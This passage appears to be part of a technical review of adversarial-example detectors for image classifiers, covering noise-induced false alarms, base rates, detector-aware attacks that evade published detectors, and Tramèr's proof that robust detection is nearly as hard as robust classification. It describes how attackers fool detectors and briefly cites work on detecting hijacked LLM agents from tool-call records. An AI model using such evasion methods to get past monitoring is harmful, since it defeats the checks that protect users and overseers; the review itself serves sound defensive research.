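Some older detectors confused noise with attacks at lower noise levels. Kalaria and colleagues measured how well several methods separated clean MNIST digits from digits with random noise. Both are harmless, so the ideal AUROC is 0.5. MagNet scored 0.61. PuVAE, an image-cleaning method that they adapted into a detector, scored 0.72 on noise and 0.60 on a Euclidean version of FGSM, so it separated clean digits from noisy ones better than from attacked ones. Their own detector, which rebuilds the image using its predicted class, scored 0.52 on the noise and 0.95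 on the attack.

Noise doesn't have to cause many false alarms. For the Gaussian noise test in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, the reported precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 3%, assuming half of the test images were attacks.

### A detector that allows for noise

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* builds a description of the noise into the detector instead of recalibrating, which is the usual way to cope with noise. The network is split, and noise on the connection between its parts comes in bursts, so most feature values arrive nearly intact and a few are badly wrong. The attacker intercepts and alters the features without knowing about the detector.

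This noise hardly affects the classifier, but it causes false alarms in a detector. On CIFAR-100 with a VGG19 network, noise described in the paper as severe lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Noise raised the false positive rate of an ordinary detector from 0.4% to 30.1%.

That detector uses an autoencoder trained on harmless features. It measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the received features h, and how far their compressed form lies from its normal position. A single corrupted value can upset both measures. The noise-aware version therefore adds two that resist outliers. If R is the list of absolute differences between h and its rebuilt version, they are the median of R and its median absolute deviation,

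MAD = median(|R_i − median(R)|).

Suppose the entries of R are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their sum of squares, the usual reconstruction error, is 55, and their median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If noise turns the 5 into 100, the reconstruction error jumps to 10,030 but the MAD is still 1. If an attack doubles every entry, the MAD doubles too. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around harmless examples only, combines the four measures.

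The table shows the results for the strongest attack at layer 20 of VGG19. The paper plots the detection rate (TPR) and false alarm rate (FPR) but tabulates accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1, a score that combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are real. The TPR and FPR below are estimates calculated from those three scores.

| Noise | Accuracy the classifier lost | TPR | FPR | AUROC | AUROC of the ordinary detector |
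|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.2 points | about 100% | about 28% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Severe | 0.6 points | about 100% | about 48% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Extreme | 8.3 points | about 23% | about 8% | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The estimates are rough, because the three figures agree across noise levels only if about 54% of the test inputs were attacks, while the paper describes a test set with 30%. Still, they show fairly clearly that as the noise grows, the detector first flags more harmless inputs and then stops catching attacks.

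The extra measures helped much more against weaker attacks. Under moderate noise, they raised the AUROC for the weakest attack from the ordinary detector's 0.35 to 0.82. They also helped more when the network was split earlier. Under severe noise, they raised the AUROC from 0.75 at layer 16 and 0.66 at layer 18 to at least 0.99 at both.

This approach depends on knowing what the noise looks like. A few large errors have little effect on the MAD, but noise that shifts every value a little, as sensor noise does, would raise it much as an attack would. The attack may also be easier to detect than a typical one. The attacker passes the features through an autoencoder and blends them with others. Even with no blending, the reported success rate on AlexNet at layer 3 was 83%, so the detector may be partly picking up the loss of detail in the autoencoder.

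### When attacks are rare

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Yun and colleagues' detector caught 99.27% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 at a threshold that flags 5% of clean images. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the detector will raise on average about 500 false alarms (9,999 × 0.05) and 0.99 real ones per 10,000 inputs, so only about one alarm in 500 will be real.

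| Share of inputs that are attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |

The first row is close to how most papers test detectors, with about as many attacked images as clean ones.

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, half of the alarms will be real only if false alarms are as rare as caught attacks. With 99.27% of attacks caught, the FPR would have to be 0.9927 / 9,999, or about 0.01%, which is 500 times lower than 5%. The usual test sets are too small to confirm such a rate. A detector with an FPR of 0.01% would flag about one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is no higher than 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean images without a single alarm.

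The calculation also assumes that the TPR stays at 99.27% when the threshold rises, which is unlikely. The same detector caught 87% of FGSM attacks at a 5% FPR and 58% at a 1% FPR.

AUROC hides this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. It also averages over all thresholds, but when attacks are rare, only the strictest thresholds are usable. In the Gaussian model of a feature shift, a detector with d′ = 3 has an AUROC of 0.98. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, then for half of its alarms to be real, the detector needs a threshold so high that it catches only about 10% of attacks.

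Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same gap in detectors that use records of an AI agent's tool calls to tell whether an attacker has taken it over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. That figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when they changed only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. The share of noisy or unusual images could plausibly affect an image detector in the same way. In the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

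Computer security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors of network intrusions still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and that rates of 1 in 1,000 were rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision alongside the true positive rate, but warns that precision is also misleading if the test set contains more attacks than real use would.

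Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the threshold for each batch of inputs so that, on average, the share of alarms that are false stays at or below a level the operator chooses. The procedure cannot make a weak detector stronger. To keep false alarms to 10% of all alarms in a batch of 10,000 inputs with one attack, the attack would usually have to score higher than every image in a clean calibration set of at least 99,999.

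Whether a detector is worth using depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. At the 5% threshold, Yun and colleagues' detector lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.5% to 88.7%, because it refused some that the classifier had labelled correctly. It raised the share of PGD images handled correctly from zero to 99.3%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the detector helps only when more than about 3.7% of inputs are attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, it helps only if missing an attack is at least 380 times as harmful as refusing a correctly labelled clean image. That may be true for a lock on a building, but probably not for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

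False alarms do less harm when refused inputs go to a fallback, such as a person who checks them. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* assumes such a fallback, which makes its high false positive rates on ImageNet easier to accept. Operators can also run the detector only where an attack is more likely or would do more damage. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests this for systems that detect fake audio and video, because concentrating checks on important decisions can raise the share of attacks among the inputs checked. If that share rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a detector with a 99.27% TPR and a 5% FPR would raise about five false alarms for each attack it detected, instead of about 500.

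## Attackers who know the detector, and why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Most of the detection rates so far were measured against attackers who ignored the detector. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten published detectors and showed that an attacker who takes the detector into account can defeat all of them. They concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had thought, and that the properties researchers believed were intrinsic to them are not.

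The geometry of the last layer suggests why detection is nearly as hard as classification. An attack only has to move the penultimate vector h across one decision boundary. Any other change it makes to the features is a by-product that an attacker who knows the detector can try to remove.

### Results when the attack targets the detector

Yun and colleagues tested RLT, their combination of layer-by-layer and output checks, against both kinds of attacker. They used a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, a perturbation budget of 8/255, and a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images. RLT handled 99% of the PGD attacks made without regard to the detector. When attackers also tried to keep the detector's score low, RLT handled 21% to 23%, depending on how they weighted the two aims.

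The first figure covers all images, while the second covers only those the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The classifier mislabels only 7.5% of clean images, so this difference can't explain the gap.

The system handles more attacks if it is allowed to flag more clean images, but this causes many false alarms. It handled 44% to 54% of the targeted attacks when it flagged a quarter of all clean images, and 69% to 75% when it flagged half of them.

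Yun and colleagues also used a second detector-aware attack, Orthogonal-PGD, and compared RLT with five other detectors. BEYOND is the one that asks an outside network for a second opinion. The other four are older:

- DLA reads the activations of a network's dense layers.
- SPAM borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images.
- SID compares how sensitive an image and a transformed version of it are to change.
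- Trapdoor plants weaknesses in the classifier on purpose, so that attacks drift towards them and give themselves away.

The table shows the share of attacks that each system handled.

| Detector | Budget 0.01, 5% FPR | Budget 0.01, 50% FPR | Budget 8/255, 5% FPR | Budget 8/255, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 75% | 99.6% | 34% | 81% |
| BEYOND | 88% | 99% | 14% | 48% |
| DLA | 63% | 84% | 0% | 28% |
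| SPAM | 1% | 46% | 0% | 38% |
| SID | 7% | 23% | 0% | 2% |
| Trapdoor | 0% | 7% | 0% | 8% |

At 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, all four older detectors scored zero. The results in the last column are nearly as bad. Randomly rejecting half of all inputs would stop at least half of the attacks, and every detector except RLT did worse than that. The attack moves images into the region that these detectors score as cleaner than average.

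The first two columns use a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. RLT and BEYOND hold up much better at this budget, probably because it leaves the attacker less room to satisfy both aims at once.

All of these figures are upper limits on the systems' worst-case robustness, because a different attack might succeed where these failed. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger detector-aware attacks remain to be tried. The choice of attack matters a good deal, since the first attack did more damage to RLT than Orthogonal-PGD did (21% to 23% against 34%).

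They also ran SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients, to check whether the system was merely hiding useful gradients from the attacker. SimBA reduced the bare classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, and the system with the detector handled 97.6% of the attacks. But SimBA queried only the classifier and never used the detector's score, so this is a detector-unaware result.

### The defenders' reply

Yun and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that fooling the classifier conflicts with fooling the detector. They tested this with gradients, which give the direction in which small pixel changes alter a quantity fastest. On 1,000 successful PGD images, they compared the direction that makes the classification more wrong with the direction that lowers the score of RT, the test that rebuilds earlier features from the penultimate ones. The median cosine between them was −0.76, an angle of about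 140 degrees, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images, so a step that helps with one aim usually hurts the other.

This is good evidence of a conflict, but a limited one. On clean images, where an attack starts, the median cosine was −0.03, so the two aims hardly interfere at first. LT, the other half of the detector, checks how stable the output is and shows no such conflict even on the PGD images, where the median was 0.09. An attacker also only needs to get the score under the threshold. In the first detector-aware test, the attack both did this and caused a wrong label on more than three quarters of the images.

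The conflict may explain why RT is more robust than LT. When attacks directly targeted the score in use and the false positive rate was 50%, RT alone handled 76% of attacks, LT alone handled 46%, and the two together handled 69%. Adding LT seems to have hurt in this test, but it helped under Orthogonal-PGD, where removing either one cut the result at a 5% false positive rate from 34% to 17%. I would not rely on either test alone to decide whether to combine them.

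A more promising defense pairs the detector with an adversarially trained classifier. Fooling such a classifier takes a larger perturbation, which leaves the attacker less of the budget for evading the detector. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, the pair handled more than 93% of the attacks aimed at both.

That figure again leaves out the images that the classifier got wrong before any attack, and adversarially trained classifiers get more of those wrong than ordinary ones do. In a separate test, Yun and colleagues counted every attacked image and used three other adversarially trained classifiers:

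| Accuracy of the classifier alone under attack | Attacks handled with the detector |
|---|---|
| 7% | 77% |
| 13% | 75% |
| 56% | 83% |

The detector helped in every case. The first row is puzzling, though, because the classifier alone was only 7% accurate under attack, barely better than an undefended one, yet the classifier and detector together handled 77% of attacks, compared with 21% to 23% for the detector on an ordinary classifier. Perhaps even weak adversarial training makes the features much easier to monitor. The attack may also have been less effective here, which I would check first.

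### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that claiming a CIFAR-10 detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 is equivalent, apart from the computing power involved, to claiming a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2022 most researchers would have doubted the classifier claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. They might well have believed the detector claim, since detection looks easier.

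Here "detector" means the whole system, which either gives a label or refuses to answer. It is robust at budget ε on an image x with true label y if it meets two conditions:

- It labels x itself as y, without refusing.
- For every altered image within ε of x, it either answers y or refuses.

The first condition excludes a system that is safe only because it refuses everything.

Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never refuses. For an input x′, which may or may not be an attack, it works as follows:

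1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it refuses, search all the points within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, output a random label.

This classifier is robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. To prove this, suppose an attacker moves such an image x to any x′ at most ε/2 away.

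If the detector accepts x′, its answer must be y, because x′ is within ε of x.

If the detector refuses x′, the search is sure to find something. The original x lies within ε/2 of x′, and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other point u first, but u is also within ε/2 of x′. By the triangle inequality,

‖u − x‖ ≤ ‖u − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So u is within ε of x. The detector accepted u, and within that distance it accepts only points that it labels y. The classifier therefore never has to guess, and it outputs y in both cases.

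The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least the detector's robust accuracy at ε. Its accuracy on clean images is also at least the detector's, because it copies every answer the detector gives.

A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Let the clean image be at 0 and let ε be 8. The detector labels everything from −1 to 1 "cat", refuses everything between 1 and 9, and labels everything from 9 upwards "dog". If an attacker moves the image to 4, the detector refuses it, and the search covers 0 to 8, where the only accepted points are labeled "cat". If the attacker moves the image to 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and finds a cat at one end and a dog at the other. The detector still catches that attack, but the search can no longer identify the right label.

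Step 2 makes this classifier impossible to run in practice. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine whole-number settings, which makes up to about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. Because the detector is a neural network, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find a point it accepts. The classifier is still fully specified, and it needs no training images beyond those used to build the detector.

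### The same idea in error-correcting codes

The construction has a precedent in the theory of sending messages over unreliable channels. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two of the three digits, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors.

The receiver can also try to repair the message by choosing the nearest valid one. This works after one error, since 010 is closer to 000 than to 111, but fails after two, since 011 is closer to 111. This code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one.

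In Tramèr's analogy, a clean image is a valid message, an adversarial example is a garbled one, and the size of the perturbation is the number of errors. Refusing an input is like detecting an error, and searching nearby for an accepted point is like correcting it.

### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

The reduction also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, Tramèr builds a detector that is robust at ε. The detector accepts the classifier's answer on an input if every point within ε/2 of that input gets the same label, and rejects the input otherwise.

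Suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 on an image x. Every point within ε/2 of x then gets the right label y, so the detector accepts x. If an attacker found an x′ within ε of x that the detector accepted with a wrong label, every point within ε/2 of x′ would have that wrong label. But the midpoint between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, so it would need two different labels, which is impossible.

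This direction reduces clean accuracy somewhat, because the detector rejects any clean image that lies too close to a boundary. In the worst case, the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy.

The midpoint argument also applies to the detectors based on Lipschitz margins, described earlier, which refuse every image within ε of a boundary. Refusing only images within ε/2 of a boundary would still catch every attack of size at most ε that starts from a correctly labelled image the detector accepts, and should cause fewer false alarms.

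### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, a reason to believe that robust detectors can exist is also a reason to believe that robust classifiers can, and vice versa. The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection or prove any particular detector's results wrong. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classifiers, and therefore robust detectors, can presumably exist.

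The result that detection is nearly as hard as classification also doesn't rule out a fast robust detector for a task where no fast robust classifier exists. Some earlier proofs show that robust classification takes too much computation on certain artificial problems. They don't carry over to detectors, because a detector would yield only a slow classifier, which the proofs allow.

Limits that hold however much computing power is available do carry over. For example, on some tasks any classifier that is accurate on clean data must do badly under attacks of size ε. The same trade-off then applies to detectors at 2ε. (Tramèr gives the detector's budget as ε/2, which appears to be a slip.)

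How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether unlimited computing power at test time would make classifiers more robust. If it would, a strong detector might imply only a robust classifier that needs too much computation to be useful, which would be unsurprising. Tramèr doesn't claim to know whether it would, but thinks it may well not. Researchers have proved that, on one artificial task, more robustness requires more data regardless of computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but much less on new ones, which also suggests a shortage of data. I find this persuasive, though it relies on what current methods can do.

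The factor of two is an advantage for detection, which is why Tramèr's title includes the word "nearly". Resisting changes of 4/255 is considerably easier than resisting changes of 8/255, so a detector can handle larger changes than a classifier of similar quality.

The theorem covers robustness to every perturbation within the budget, so it doesn't apply to a detector's performance against attackers who ignore the detector. The proof also needs a measure of perturbation size that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which change a small region of a picture by any amount, counts neighbouring altered pixels and doesn't obey this inequality.

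### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors. Most of the original papers report error rates and not robust accuracy, so he converted them with a simple bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (FPR + share of attacks missed + share of clean images misclassified).

The system can fail on an image only if the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector flags the clean version, or the detector misses the attack. Adding the three rates counts some images more than once, so the true failure rate may be lower than their sum.

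He then compared each result at ε with the best classifier he knew of at ε/2. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. None of the 12 papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Four of the detectors appeared in earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Robust accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
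| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7, Euclidean | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255, maximum norm | at least 81% | 59% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2, Euclidean | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0, Euclidean | at least 67% | 54% |

The clearest case is a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues. They tested it against attackers who knew about it, and their MNIST results imply a robust accuracy of at least 74% at a Euclidean budget of 8.9. But that budget is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine picture of an 8 and stay within the budget, and a detector that flagged the 8 would also flag clean images. The attack they used must therefore have been far from the worst possible.

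Most of the other papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. That is a little harsh on anyone who claimed only to catch ordinary attacks, but it is fair to readers, who can easily mistake a 95% detection rate for a measure of security.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a detector is robust. Two detectors passed because existing classifiers could match their modest results, but those results could still be wrong.

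### The bound applied to a recent detector

RLT came out after the audit, and its detector-unaware results can go through the same calculation. At 8/255, the detector flags 5% of clean images and misses 0.7% of PGD attacks, and the classifier mislabels 7.5% of clean images:

1 − (5% + 0.7% + 7.5%) ≈ 87%.

If that held in the worst case, it would imply a classifier with 87% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the record of 79% as of 2022.

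Classifiers have improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. A smaller perturbation budget can't lower accuracy more than a larger one, so this model's accuracy at 4/255 is between those two numbers. A straight line between them gives about 84%, but that is only a guess. The implied 87% may or may not beat the current best, so it stands out less clearly than it would have in 2022.

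The result would still be remarkable, because the leaderboard model is a very large network that gets its robustness from adversarial training, while RLT protects a network with 1.7 million parameters and learns only from clean images. The result also depends on the attack. RLT catches 88.9% of AutoAttack images, and the same calculation with that figure gives 76%.

In Yun and colleagues' own tests, the system handled at most 23% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly, or about 22% of all images, once the attack took the detector into account. The 87% figure is for attackers who don't know the detector is there.

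The same reasoning applies to the 93% for the detector paired with an adversarially trained classifier. The CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel surveyed at 8/255 average 87.5% accuracy on clean images. If the classifier in the pair was about as accurate, the mislabelled images, false alarms and successful attacks add up to at most 23%. That leaves a robust accuracy of about 77% at 8/255, which implies that a classifier with 77% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. This is close to the 2022 record, from a small network. It isn't impossible, but it is high enough that I would want to see stronger attacks on the pair before relying on the 93%.

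In Bunzel's figures, adversarial training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 7.6 percentage points compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture. RLT's false alarms lower it by only about 3.8 points. RLT is also very effective against attackers who ignore it. Against attackers who adapt to the defense, however, the average adversarially trained model in the survey keeps a robust accuracy of 53%, more than twice what RLT kept on an ordinary classifier.

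### Certified detectors

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget can succeed on a given image, so evaluators don't have to guess whether a stronger attack within that budget would work.

The theorem closely fits the certified results. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considers has 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. By the second construction, this gives an impractical detector with 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues had already built a practical certified detector in 2021 that reached 37% at 8/255. At double these budgets, the figures were 33% for the classifier (at 8/255) and 32% for the detector (at 16/255).

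Tramèr notes that the theorem means less here, because anyone with unlimited computing power could certify an existing robust classifier by checking every point around each image. Still, the match supports the idea that, with current techniques, letting a classifier refuse inputs about doubles the perturbation budget it can withstand. Certified detection also remains far from the detection rates above 90% that most papers report.

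### What "provable" detection guarantees

The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* reaches about 98% accuracy against PGD and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. It also comes with theorems, but they are much weaker than a certificate.

The detector compares an image's deep features with a scrambled copy of its pixels. To make the copy, it rounds every pixel value up or down to a neighbouring prime number, and a secret random bit for each value decides which way. With two decimal places, for example, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41, because 38 lies between the primes 37 and 41. The detector then finds the stored clean images closest to the input, once by deep features and once by rounded pixels, and measures how differently the two groups are spaced. An attack should disturb the first group more than the second.

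One guarantee is that rounding removes any change to a single pixel that is too small to reach the next prime. With four decimal places, the largest change this covers is about 0.0018, less than half of one step out of 255. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so the guarantee has little relevance to real attacks.

The central theorem concerns the measured difference between the two groups of neighbours. With high probability, its value for an attacked image differs from its value for a clean image by at least a margin τ. But τ is the largest of three numbers, one of which is zero. If the other two are negative, τ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The result that a simple threshold rarely makes mistakes holds only when τ is positive.

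The margin grows with the square of the perturbation budget, minus a term for how spread out the clean neighbours are, so it may not be positive when perturbations are small. This growth also depends on an assumption that limits how far an attack moves the features on average, which doesn't stop an attacker from moving them less.

One of the supporting bounds also assumes that the attack leaves the image's nearest neighbours in feature space unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the detector's rationale, which is that attacks push images towards a different class, where they would normally acquire new neighbours.

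The theorems also cover only the local comparison, which by itself was 63% to 76% accurate across four attacks. The working detector adds a comparison with cluster centres from the training data, and a trained classifier combines the measurements. The two comparisons together reached 97% to 98% accuracy.

The two detector-aware tests used attackers who knew the detector's design but not its secret bits. The detector caught 84% to 90% of those attacks on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small grey images. Relying on a secret key is accepted practice in cryptography, where designers assume that everything else is public, but a cryptographic key has to withstand an attacker who can query the system many times. Neither test covers an attacker who has learned the bits. Once the bits are fixed and known, the system is an ordinary detector and Tramèr's theorem applies, so claiming that it is still robust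 also means claiming to have a robust classifier at half the perturbation budget.
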